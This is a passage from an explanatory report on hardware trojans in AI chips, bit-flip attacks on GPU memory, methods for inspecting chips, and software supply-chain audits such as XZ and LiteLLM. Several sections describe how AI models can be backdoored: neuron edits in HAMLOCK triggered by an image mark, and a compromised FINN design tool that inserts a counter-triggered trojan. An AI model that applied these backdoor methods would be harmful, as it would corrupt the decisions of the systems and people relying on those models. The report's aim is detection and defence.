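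This trojan is harder to see than A2 but easier to catch by testing. It has no trigger, so any program that attempts forbidden access will get it, and a routine test of the access protection would expose the problem. Dorschel and colleagues say that adding a trigger would take many more swaps. The chip company can also avoid the problem by not using look-alike cells.

### HAMLOCK and FINN-Tro

A trojan that attacks an AI model through its input may need a trigger that recognises something in a picture, which would normally take a lot of circuitry. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the model itself for the recognition.

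The attacker alters up to three of the model's neurons, the small units of calculation in a neural network. The altered neurons produce unusually high values whenever a chosen mark, such as a red square, appears in an image. One hidden circuit in the chip monitors a few bits of those values. When they cross a threshold, a second circuit raises the score of the answer the attacker wants. On a clean chip, the altered model still gives correct answers, even for images with the mark. An auditor who examined only the model would not see the wrong answers that reveal a backdoor held entirely in its weights.

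The attack worked every time on three standard image datasets (handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs), and the model's accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The hidden circuits added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. Amgain and colleagues argue that nobody could distinguish such a small addition from normal manufacturing variation, but they ran no hardware detection tests.

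The HAMLOCK paper also explicitly excludes commercial GPUs and CPUs. The attack is aimed at custom chips for small devices, where the manufacturer may receive the customer's model and load it onto the hardware, giving one attacker access to both. An agency that loads its own model onto Nvidia processors does not give the chip's manufacturer this access. A GPU is also a harder target because software determines which part of the chip calculates which neuron, so an attacker would not know where to put a fixed circuit.

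In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attack the design tool rather than the model. The tool, FINN, is an open-source program that converts a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose logic the buyer can configure after manufacture. Ahmed and colleagues altered FINN so that it added a trojan to the network's last layer, where the circuit calculates a score for each possible answer.

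The trigger counts the images the circuit has processed. In the experiments it fired at the fifth image, and in the most damaging version it stayed on after that. The payload added a large number to the score of one class, so the circuit gave the same answer for every image. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on small photographs, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Milder versions acted only on every fifth image or swapped the scores of two classes, and the smallest loss of accuracy was 0.90%.

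FINN checks the generated circuit's output against the original model's, but the check uses only one input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. A user who ran ten images in a row on the finished chip would notice the most damaging version. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a much higher count, and a longer test would also miss it.

The trojan increased the circuit's use of the FPGA's basic logic blocks by up to 6.71% for the digit network and 2.50% for the photograph network. An auditor with a clean copy of the circuit could easily measure a difference that large. A buyer who has only the altered version of FINN can't produce a clean copy, so the practical check is to rebuild the circuit with an independently obtained copy of the tool and compare the two circuits. The buyer can then load the clean circuit onto the same FPGA, a repair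 that isn't possible when a trojan is built into silicon.

### One flipped bit in GPU memory

An AI chip can be dangerous even if nobody has planted anything in it. In Rowhammer, a known weakness of computer memory, a program reads some rows of memory cells so often that electric charge leaks from a neighbouring row and a stored bit changes. *GPUHammer*, a University of Toronto paper (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), reported the first such attack on a separate Nvidia graphics processor, the A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud providers. Changing a bit took at least 12,300 activations of a single row before the memory next refreshed itself.

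They found eight bits that they could flip. The most useful ones could fall on the top bit of the exponent in a 16-bit model weight, where changing a zero to a one typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. Flips in less important bits made almost no difference.

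The attack required the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with the GPU's error correction off. Lin and colleagues found that turning error correction on would stop their attack but slow AI programs by 3% to 10%. They saw no flips on the A100, a server processor with a different type of memory.

In April 2026, Toronto researchers went further and showed that flipped bits in GPU memory could lead to control of the whole computer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026). The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports another attack, which gets past the error correction and can corrupt a model's weights without leaving a trace. The GPUThor researchers confirmed it on four workstation cards and found no flips in the high-bandwidth memory that large AI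 processors use.

These weaknesses have no secret trigger, so any researcher with the same card can look for them, publish the result and test a repair. An agency can reduce the risk by keeping untrusted programs off its GPUs, but a trojan triggered by a mark in an image would work even on a machine that nobody else uses. Users would also quickly notice a classifier that gets almost everything wrong, while a trojan could change only one answer in a million.

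### No publicly confirmed case

In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a real hardware trojan and that all examples came from academia. This is still true of the public record on commercial AI chips. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of incidents in AI accelerators, and Smith and Ingram cite an academic survey to support their warning about trojans in AI processors. China's accusation about Nvidia's H20 remains unproven.

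Amgain and colleagues say that documented backdoors exist in military-grade FPGAs. The best-known claim dates from 2012, when two researchers in Britain reported a secret key that unlocked undocumented access to an Actel chip. Microsemi, which owned Actel, replied that they had described an internal test facility that it disabled before shipping. Under either account the chip had hidden functionality, but nobody showed that it was a malicious trojan.

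Attackers also have good reasons to choose other methods over a hardware trojan. They have to add the trojan to the circuit before the chip is made, often years before they need it, and they cannot repair it if it fails. It also leaves permanent evidence in the silicon. An attacker who can alter the chip's firmware can do so after the sale, correct mistakes with another update and delete the change afterwards.

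## Can inspection find a hidden change in a chip?

Inspection can find many hidden changes in a chip, but the most reliable methods require the original design files, which an agency that buys an AI processor rarely has. In one large public test, researchers who had the files found 37 of 40 small changes in four chips. Each method also covers only some of the stages at which an attacker could act. Engineers who review a design cannot see what a foundry does to it later, and a laboratory that compares a chip with its design file will miss a trojan that is already in the file.

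| Method | What the inspector compares | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The design with written rules | Design code | Anything the rules leave out; changes made after design |
| Information-flow tracking | The paths that labelled data can take with the permitted paths | Design code | Sabotage that moves no labelled data; changes made after design |
| Machine learning on circuit graphs | Each gate with known trojans, or with the rest of the circuit | The full list of gates and wires | Trojans that resemble ordinary logic; changes made after design |
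| Electrical and power measurement | One chip with another that is known to be clean | A clean chip, and usually the design | Small or inactive circuits |
| Infrared imaging | A picture of the chip with its layout or with another chip | The exposed back of the chip | Individual gates in modern chips |
| Electron microscopy | A picture of each gate with the layout | The layout file and a chip to destroy | Look-alike gates, altered doping and any layer the laboratory does not image |

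### Proofs and labelled data

Engineers can review a chip's design while it is still code. In a formal proof, an engineer writes a rule that the circuit must obey, and software checks the rule against every possible input and internal state. A long trigger doesn't prevent detection, because the software works backwards through the logic instead of trying values one at a time. In the earlier example of a 64-bit value that turns off memory protection, the rule could be that only the operating system may turn protection off. The software could then produce the secret value as an example that breaks the rule.

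A formal proof checks a design only against the rules it is given. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) points out that such a proof can replace a golden reference only when the rules describe everything the design may do, and that engineers can write such complete rules only for restricted classes of circuit. Checking also becomes much harder as a circuit grows, so companies divide large designs and simplify the parts.

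Information-flow tracking needs fewer rules. The engineer labels some data as secret, such as an encryption key, and software follows the label from gate to gate. If the label can reach an output that should never depend on the key, the design contains a possible leak, whatever would trigger it. But encrypted text always depends on the key, so the engineer has to allow exceptions for paths like this, and an attacker could hide a leak in one. The method could also miss a circuit that counts to a billion and then spoils a multiplication, because that circuit might not move any labelled data.

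Engineers have begun to use language models to write these rules and tests. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey such tools and try the approach on NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. They tested the module that receives configuration commands and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. Their automated system listed what an attacker might want to control, picked a likely weakness and wrote the test commands. In simulation, 30 of the 31 commands reached other parts of the accelerator without any check on the sender's permission, and the other went to an unused address.

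Nvidia may have expected the surrounding chip to make that check, so the result does not prove that any product is vulnerable. Nobody was looking for a trojan either. The work still shows what an auditor can learn about an accelerator from its source code, though Nvidia does not publish the code of its server processors.

### Machine learning on circuit graphs

Before manufacture, software turns the design code into a netlist, a list of every logic gate and the wires between them. Researchers treat this list as a graph and train programs to identify gates that belong to a trojan. They usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of trojan gates the program found with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

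*TrojanLoC* (2025) describes a detector that uses language models to read a chip's design code before software converts it into gates. On more than 17,000 designs with four families of trojan, the detector scored 0.99 at identifying the affected module and 0.92 at identifying the affected lines.

Detectors can also do well because their designers know what to look for. In a 2025 contest run by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, teams received the code of ten trojan types and then searched 60 new netlists for them. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, wrote rules by hand for each type, such as a search for a particular chain of storage cells. The rules identified all 40 altered netlists and cleared 19 of the 20 clean ones, taking under a minute for the whole set. Their average F1 for locating the trojan's gates was 0.957,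 compared with 0.254 for a small language model that the researchers trained on the contest's public examples.

The top five contest teams averaged 0.886 on the altered netlists but wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones. The hand-written rules did better, but they cover only the ten types. Several also rely on related wires having similar names, so an attacker could defeat them by renaming the wires.

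Popryho and colleagues' program looks for trojans without learning from examples of them. It rewrites a netlist so that every gate is a two-input AND gate, and marks each wire that inverts its signal. It then learns which connections are typical of that circuit and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are. An analyst would inspect the gates at the top of the list. Across 14 circuits, the top 10% of the list contained 60% of the trojan gates on average.

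Results for individual circuits varied widely around that average. In a small multiplier circuit called c6288, the top 10% of gates included every trojan gate. In another standard circuit, s15850, it included only 10% of them, no better than choosing gates at random. The largest test circuit had 9.87 million gates, 171 of which belonged to trojans. The top 10% included about nine in ten of these, but an analyst would have had to review 987,000 gates to find them.

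Test circuits also often resemble the training circuits, which raises detectors' scores. Trust-Hub, the standard public collection of hardware trojans, contains several altered versions of the same few designs. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*. Using 16 netlists based on five designs, with 49,124 gates in total, they trained the same detectors in three ways.

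Random forest, a common detection method, scored an F1 of 0.914 when tested on a random tenth of the mixed gates at a time. It scored 0.636 when one whole netlist was held back for testing, and 0.460 when every version of one design was held back, so that the detector had never seen the circuit around the trojan. XGBoost, also widely used, fell from 0.946 to 0.464. In the hardest test, random forest found 39% of the trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the clean ones. At that rate, a design with ten million gates would produce about 31,000 false alarms.

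Xiao and colleagues warn that five designs are too few for a general estimate. Even so, an agency that reads about a detector that scored 0.99 should ask whether the test included circuits unrelated to those in training. An auditor examining a new AI processor would be checking such unrelated circuits, as in the last test.

### How the test circuits differ from an AI accelerator

The test circuits are much smaller than an AI accelerator. An AND gate takes about six transistors, so the 9.87-million-gate circuit would have about 60 million transistors. A chip with 60 billion would have a thousand times as many. Most Trust-Hub circuits have only a few thousand gates. The largest circuits in the study by Popryho and colleagues combine a small processor with encryption hardware, and none is an AI accelerator.

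Real chips also contain legitimate circuits that look suspicious. Manufacturers add hardware for factory testing, which stays idle in normal use, much as a trojan does. The Trust-Hub circuits in the same study have no such hardware, so they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms it would cause. Popryho and colleagues propose removing the test hardware before the analysis. That would shorten the list of suspicious circuits, but it would also exclude circuits like the test facility in the disputed Actel chip.

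The trojans are unrealistic too, because researchers fixed their designs before training began. A real attacker could test a draft trojan against a published detector and adjust the trojan until the detector missed it. Xiao and colleagues note that researchers have already trained a program to build trojans that evade this kind of analysis.

A hidden change might be easier to find in an accelerator than in an ordinary processor of the same size, because an accelerator repeats the same arithmetic units many times. Popryho and colleagues found that trojans stood out more clearly in their larger and more repetitive circuits. A fair test would need the netlist of a commercial accelerator, a trojan designed to avoid detection, and an analyst who did not know whether the netlist contained one.

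### Testing and measuring a finished chip

The methods described so far require design files, but an agency that has only the chip can still run programs on it and measure its behaviour. About 98% of the microelectronic parts used in defence are commercial products, according to a 2022 report cited in *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026). *COVERT* explains that most trojan research does not apply to such parts, because it assumes that the inspector has a clean chip, can see the design or can add protective circuits before manufacture.

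COVERT uses a processor whose design is public to develop tests for similar processors whose designs are unknown. The researchers identified 368 events that seldom happen inside the public design, such as an unusual combination of memory errors. A language model then wrote about 500 programs to cause these events, revising any that failed. The researchers ran the programs on two other open-source processors, which they treated as purchased products with unknown designs. On each, the programs caused more than 80% of the rarest events.

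This approach improves on random testing when a trigger depends on a rare event. It does little when the trigger is a secret 64-bit value, which no public design would reveal. The researchers could confirm each event by checking signals inside the simulated processors, while an agency with a real chip would see only the chip's outputs. The agency would also need a public design that closely resembles the chip, and there is no obvious one for current AI processors.

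Side-channel fingerprinting can reveal a hardware trojan without activating its payload. An inspector runs the same programs on a clean chip and a suspect chip, then compares their current draw, electromagnetic emissions and signal delays. Even an inactive trojan uses a little power, and its trigger may slow the wires it monitors.

Inspection is difficult because clean chips also differ from one another. Slight variations in manufacturing change the power use of every transistor and can mask the effect of a very small circuit. A circuit as small as the A2 trojan would be especially hard to notice in a chip the size of an AI accelerator. Popryho and colleagues add that the inspector needs high-quality measurements or a detailed physical model.

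An inspector without a clean chip can measure a batch and look for outliers, but this works only if the altered chips are a minority. The inspector can also measure a few chips, then take them apart to confirm that they are clean, and use their measurements as the reference for the rest. This method can check thousands of chips with an expensive examination of only a few, but it depends on the laboratory being able to recognise a trojan in the chips it takes apart.

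Lasers can give a more local measurement. The inspector shines a laser through the back of a running chip and uses the reflected light to tell which transistors are on. Parvin, Goli and colleagues (2023) propose this for finding layout changes too small for power measurements or ordinary tests to detect. The inspector still needs the design to know what the transistors in each place should be doing.

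Dorschel and colleagues, whose work on look-alike gates appeared earlier, recommend routine electrical testing because it is cheap and leaves the chip intact, but not as a substitute for looking at the silicon.

### Infrared pictures through the silicon

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a near-infrared camera can photograph a circuit through the back of the chip without destroying the chip. The inspector may have to remove a heat sink or part of the package first. The inspector can then use the picture to check that the chip has the expected size and arrangement of memory and logic, and may find a substituted chip or a large added block.

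Near-infrared imaging cannot show fine detail on a modern processor. The light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, and an ordinary lens cannot separate details much less than 500 nanometres apart. On a 28-nanometre chip, neighbouring transistors are only about 100 nanometres apart. Special lenses improve the picture, but not enough to identify each gate on a current AI chip.

Chip companies could make infrared inspection more informative. Dorschel and colleagues cite proposals to build tiny metal structures into each type of gate so that the types look different under near-infrared light. X-ray imaging can already reveal much finer detail without destroying the chip, but at high resolution it has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building.

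### Red Team vs. Blue Team

Electron microscopes can resolve individual gates, but the laboratory must destroy the chip to use one. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the main public test, which involved Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office and researchers in Germany and Belgium. The test covered four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

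The test used real chips with simulated trojans. Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, and a factory had already made them, so nobody could alter the silicon. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he altered the design files instead, so each untouched chip differed from its file as a tampered chip would differ from a clean file. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. The other researchers, the blue team, received the chips and the altered files without knowing what the changes were or where to look.

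The blue team milled silicon off the back of each chip and dissolved more with choline hydroxide. This exposed the lowest layer of the circuit, which contains the standard cells. They took several thousand overlapping pictures with an electron microscope, joined them and used the coordinates in the design file to crop out an image of each cell.

Software then looked for added cells and replaced cells. To find added cells, it searched the places where the design file showed only filler, the blank cells that occupy unused space. Unlike filler, working cells contain vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with another of the same labelled type on the same chip. The team therefore needed no pictures of a clean chip, but it did need the design file, which gave the expected type and position of every cell.

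| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the pictures | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
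| Time to run the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found every added cell and missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and people could check them by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, so a clean room would help. A better microscope would also help, but Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the medical technology trade fair COMPAMED that a new one would cost millions of dollars.

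This is strong evidence that a laboratory with the right file can find very small changes made at a foundry, since only 40 cells in 3.4 million differed. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could catch a careful attacker, because the changes were at random positions and nobody chose the replacement cells to resemble the originals.

### Look-alike cells and unseen layers

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures with a different method. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into an average pattern of vias, then checked whether each cell better matched the pattern for its labelled type or for another type. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software misidentified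 bright spots in the pictures as vias. The analysis ran on a laptop and needed two to four hours of human review per chip.

Dorschel and colleagues then simulated the swaps that a better-informed attacker would choose, replacing cells with their closest look-alikes. On the 28-nanometre chip, the method missed most swaps between the five pairs of cells that look identical. A sharper image would not solve this, because the cells in each pair have the same pattern of vias. Different cells were also more alike on this chip, with an average similarity of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the older chips. The researchers expect the problem to worsen in newer processes, although they had only one 28-nanometre library.

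A chip company can leave look-alike cells out of its design, but the buyer of a finished chip cannot. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre processor design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design.

Other changes do not appear in these pictures. The blue team photographed the layer that contains the cells and did not check the wiring above it, so an attacker who reconnected existing cells could have escaped notice. To inspect the wiring, a laboratory must remove and photograph the metal layers one by one, which takes longer and requires different treatment for each material. Altered doping requires another technique. Some electron microscope methods can show it, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip well in this way would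 be expensive and difficult.

### The time needed for a full-size processor

The time needed to photograph a chip depends heavily on the resolution. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times from about two minutes to more than 30 days for the same 1.5-millimetre-square chip, made with an older 130-nanometre process. A quick scan might reveal a large added circuit, but finding a single swapped cell requires much finer images.

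The blue team's 28-nanometre test chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre to photograph. A large AI processor has about 800 square millimetres of silicon, so one microscope at that speed would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. Using several microscopes could shorten this, and machines built for photographing chips are faster. However, a current AI processor has smaller features, which would require more detailed pictures.

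The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the chip. At the rate the blue team saw at 28 nanometres, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000. A laboratory can reduce both burdens by examining only the most sensitive parts, such as the memory protection and encryption circuits, but it needs the design file to find them. An attacker could also place the trojan elsewhere on the chip and run a wire to those parts.

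### What can serve as a golden reference

Every comparison in this section relies on a reference that is assumed to be clean. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design file was clean and that tampering could happen only at the factory or during shipping, so their method does not cover trojans added during design.

The inspector also needs the right design file. Chip companies revise their designs, and foundries adjust the layout to suit their equipment, so the inspector must know which differences to expect. For a commercial AI processor, the chip company and its foundry hold that information. The agency would have to persuade them to share it or rely on the companies' own inspection.

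An agency without the file can still compare its chip with one it bought anonymously. If the two differ, someone may have altered the agency's shipment, or the manufacturer may have released a new version. A match doesn't rule out a trojan, since both chips could carry the same one.

An inspector can use the chip itself as a limited reference. In an accelerator with thousands of identical arithmetic units, the inspector could compare each unit with its neighbours and investigate any that looked different, without needing secret files. This would not help with a change that the attacker made in every unit, or with circuits that appear only once, which often include those that control access to the rest of the chip.

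### How many chips an agency would have to destroy

Dissolving the back of a chip to inspect it makes the chip unusable, so an agency can examine only a sample. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 10,000 accelerators and the laboratory recognises every altered chip it receives. If the agency picks 100 at random, each altered chip has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The agency would destroy 100 accelerators for only about a 10% chance of finding an altered one.

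The agency would have to destroy about 2,590 chips, more than a quarter of its stock, for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $78 million before any laboratory work. The number it would have to destroy depends greatly on how many chips were altered.

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chance of finding one by destroying 100 | Number to destroy for a 95% chance |
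|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,588 |
| 100 | 64% | 294 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 29 |

Imperfect inspection lowers the chance of detection. If the laboratory recognised an altered chip only half the time, destroying 100 chips would give about a 5% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips. A 95% chance would require destroying nearly 5,200.

The agency can improve on random sampling by destroying one unit from each delivery for inspection. An attacker who intercepts shipments, as the NSA did, may alter every unit in one delivery and none elsewhere. In that case, sampling each delivery would be far more effective than drawing the same number of units from the whole stock. The agency can also take infrared images and power measurements of every accelerator, since these leave it working, and send any with unusual results to the electron microscope. This would improve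 the odds of finding a swapped chip or a large addition, but a trojan made by exchanging a few cells would probably pass the infrared and power checks.

If the change is in the shared design, every chip carries it, so the agency needs to examine only one. But the laboratory would have no clean chip to compare it with, so someone would have to work out what the circuit does and notice that it does something it should not. Without the design code, that means reconstructing the logic of tens of billions of transistors from images. Engineers who have the code could instead use proofs and information-flow tracking, but these would reveal the trojan only if the engineers had written a rule that it breaks.

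## How are firmware, drivers and software packages audited?

An auditor checks software by tracing the program on the machine back to reviewed source code. This is easier than checking a chip in one respect, because the auditor can use a checksum to compare a whole file with an approved copy in seconds, without destroying anything. With the full source code and a controlled build, the auditor can also show that nobody altered the program on its way to the server. But the auditor must still recognise any backdoor in the source, and the suppliers of an AI server keep much of the source code for its firmware and drivers secret.

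### Bills of materials

The audit starts with a bill of materials, a list of a product's components. AI software needs one because a single Python program can install hundreds of packages that its developers never chose, each required by another package.

In July 2026, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies set out what the list should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) asks for each component's name, version, producer, licence and dependencies, and now also a checksum of the executable file. The 2021 edition required only top-level components, while the new one also covers the components of those components. If information is missing, the entry should state whether it is unknown or withheld, so a buyer knows where to press the supplier.

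The author also signs the list, but a signature does not show that it is complete. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as outside the document's scope and suggests using binary analysis tools to look for unlisted components. A supplier is unlikely to list a function it is hiding, and it cannot list anything an intruder added without its knowledge.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI system needs entries beyond the general ones. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems, to be used in addition to the general minimum elements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* lists seven clusters of elements. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 document to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

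### Reading the source code

A reviewer checks the source code for hardcoded passwords, unexplained network connections, commands that run whatever text they receive, and cryptographic constants of unknown origin. Automated tools can flag many of these, but a person has to decide whether each one is legitimate.

Reviewers cannot read all the code because there is too much of it. The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need more than a century of full-time work, and the kernel changes every day. Reviewers therefore concentrate on code that handles outside input, checks logins or installs updates.

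Malicious code can also look like a typing error. In November 2003, someone slipped two lines into a copy of the Linux kernel's source code. The lines appeared to check whether a program's user was the administrator, whose user number is 0, but they used one equals sign instead of two. In C, two equals signs compare values and one assigns a value, so the code would have set the user number to 0 and given administrator rights to any program that made a certain unusual request. Developers noticed the change because the copy no longer matched the main repository.

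### Reproducible builds and the installed program

Reviewing source code is useful only if the installed program was built from it. Auditors can check this by compiling the source again and comparing the result with the installed program, but two builds of the same source usually differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Compilers and packaging tools may record the build time, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. To make a build reproducible, developers set a fixed date, sort the files and specify the exact version of every tool. Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, can rebuild more than nine in ten of its packages identically in its tests.

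If two teams build the same source code on separate machines and get the same checksum, an intruder on only one of those machines cannot have altered the result. An independent rebuild would have exposed the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion, because the intruders had changed only the company's build server.

The auditor then compares the rebuilt program with the one on the device to establish binary equivalence. Suppliers often add a digital signature after the build, so the auditor has to exclude it from the comparison. A compromised device can return a clean copy of its firmware, but an auditor can avoid this by reading the storage chip with separate equipment. If the supplier's build is not reproducible, someone has to explain every difference. The UK's auditors of Huawei worked on this problem for years.

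### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Even when a program matches its source code exactly, the compiler remains unchecked. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had warned of the danger ten years earlier in a security review of Multics, an older operating system.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that detected when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself and inserted both changes into the result. He could then delete both from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, even though the backdoor no longer appeared in any source code. A reproducible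 build would not reveal it, because everyone who used that compiler would get the same backdoored program.

David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes how an auditor who has a suspect compiler's source code can check that compiler using a second, independent one.

1. The auditor compiles A's source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result is a new compiler, X. Its bytes differ from A's because B writes machine code in its own way, but X follows the same source and so should behave as an honest A would.
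2. The auditor compiles A's source again, this time with X, to get compiler Y.
3. The auditor compares Y with a copy of A that A itself compiled from the same source. If A is honest, the two are identical, because X and A follow the same instructions. If A inserts hidden code into itself, they differ.

Compiler B can be slow or old, since the auditor uses it only once, but it must not contain a matching backdoor. The build must also be reproducible. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor, which the test exposed. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone must still review the source.

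### Signed build records

Few buyers can rebuild everything they install, so they may rely on a signed record of how the supplier built it. Two common open schemes are SLSA and in-toto. SLSA grades the build process. Level 1 requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build and keep its signing key away from the code it compiles. In-toto covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may carry it out, and each participant signs the checksums of the files that went in and came out. A file swapped between two steps would then cause a checksum mismatch.

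A malicious package can have a genuine build record. In December 2024 an attacker tampered with stored files that the automatic build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, reused from earlier runs. The official build service then added a cryptocurrency miner to the package, and the signed record correctly listed the project's own repository and build process. The attacker later used a stolen credential to upload more malicious versions directly. Those had no build record, so a buyer who required one would have rejected them.

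Large projects face this risk too. TensorFlow is one of the main libraries for building AI models, and Smith and Ingram describe errors in its build automation that would have let an attacker take over its build machines and create malicious releases.

### Vulnerability scanning

A vulnerability scanner compares the names and versions in a bill of materials with databases of published flaws. It uses few enough resources to run every night, and it often gives the first warning that an approved product has become unsafe.

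Checking software for published flaws by version number works only if the version number is informative. Debian often fixes a flaw without moving to the supplier's newest version, so a scanner may report a flaw that no longer exists. Suppliers can reduce these false alarms by publishing a statement that a particular flaw does not affect their product. Scanners also miss flaws in code that a programmer has copied from another project without listing it. A clean scan means that nobody has published a flaw in the listed versions, so it gives almost no evidence about a new backdoor.

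### XZ as a test of the whole chain

XZ is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), versions 5.6.0 (late February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March) contained malicious code.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the XZ backdoor's code was in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The line that unpacked it appeared only in the release archives, the source code packages that Linux distributors download. During a build, that line started a script that added the hidden code to XZ's library if the target was 64-bit x86 Linux and the build was for a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats.

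The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. SSH does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other distributors modify SSH to work with another system component, which loads XZ's library. Once loaded, the backdoor redirected the function that checks login keys to its own code. Later analyses showed that an attacker with the right secret key could run any command on the server.

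| Check | What it would have shown for XZ 5.6.1 |
|---|---|
| Bill of materials | The correct name, version and checksum of a backdoored library |
| Review of the repository | Two test files with unreadable contents, but not the line that unpacked them |
| Rebuild from the release archive | A match, since the rebuilt program has the same backdoor |
| Rebuild from the repository | A mismatch, since the rebuilt program is clean |
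| Signature on the archive | Valid |
| Distributor's build record | A genuine build from the official archive |
| Record of how the archive was made | A line that the repository does not contain |
| Vulnerability scan | Nothing before 29 March 2024, when Freund published his report |

The two checks that started from the repository would have caught the backdoor only if somebody had taken the mismatch seriously. Release archives routinely contain generated files that are not in the repository, so distributors expected differences. Tan could also have put the missing line in the repository. Both checks would then have passed, and only a reviewer could have caught it. One clue for a careful reviewer, which Freund noticed, was that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two test files.

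The signature did not help because Tan held the signing key. Replying on the same mailing list, Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the older archives on the project's website, since the attacker could have altered and re-signed them. CISA's current rules would not have drawn attention to the test files either, because a bill of materials may leave out files that are not code. A full bill of materials would have been more useful after the discovery, when administrators needed to know which machines had the library.

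Freund, a software engineer who said he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because SSH logins on his test system were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a memory-checking tool. The backdoor caused the delay by searching tables in memory for the functions it would change. When Freund found it, few distributors had included the bad versions, mostly in pre-release software. A faster backdoor might have reached the stable versions that agencies use. Auditors can copy part of what Freund did by recording how long common operations take and investigating any update that changes those times without a stated reason.

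### Two attacks on AI packages

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies. Both versions collected passwords and access keys. One also installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The attackers gained access through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner they had already compromised, which LiteLLM's developers ran during their builds. Auditors therefore need to check their own tools the same way they check the products they audit.

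The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public repository, so comparing the released package with the repository would have exposed it, as it would have for XZ. Delaying the update would also have helped, because the Python package index blocked the malicious versions within hours. An agency that holds routine updates for a few days lets other users encounter such attacks first, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

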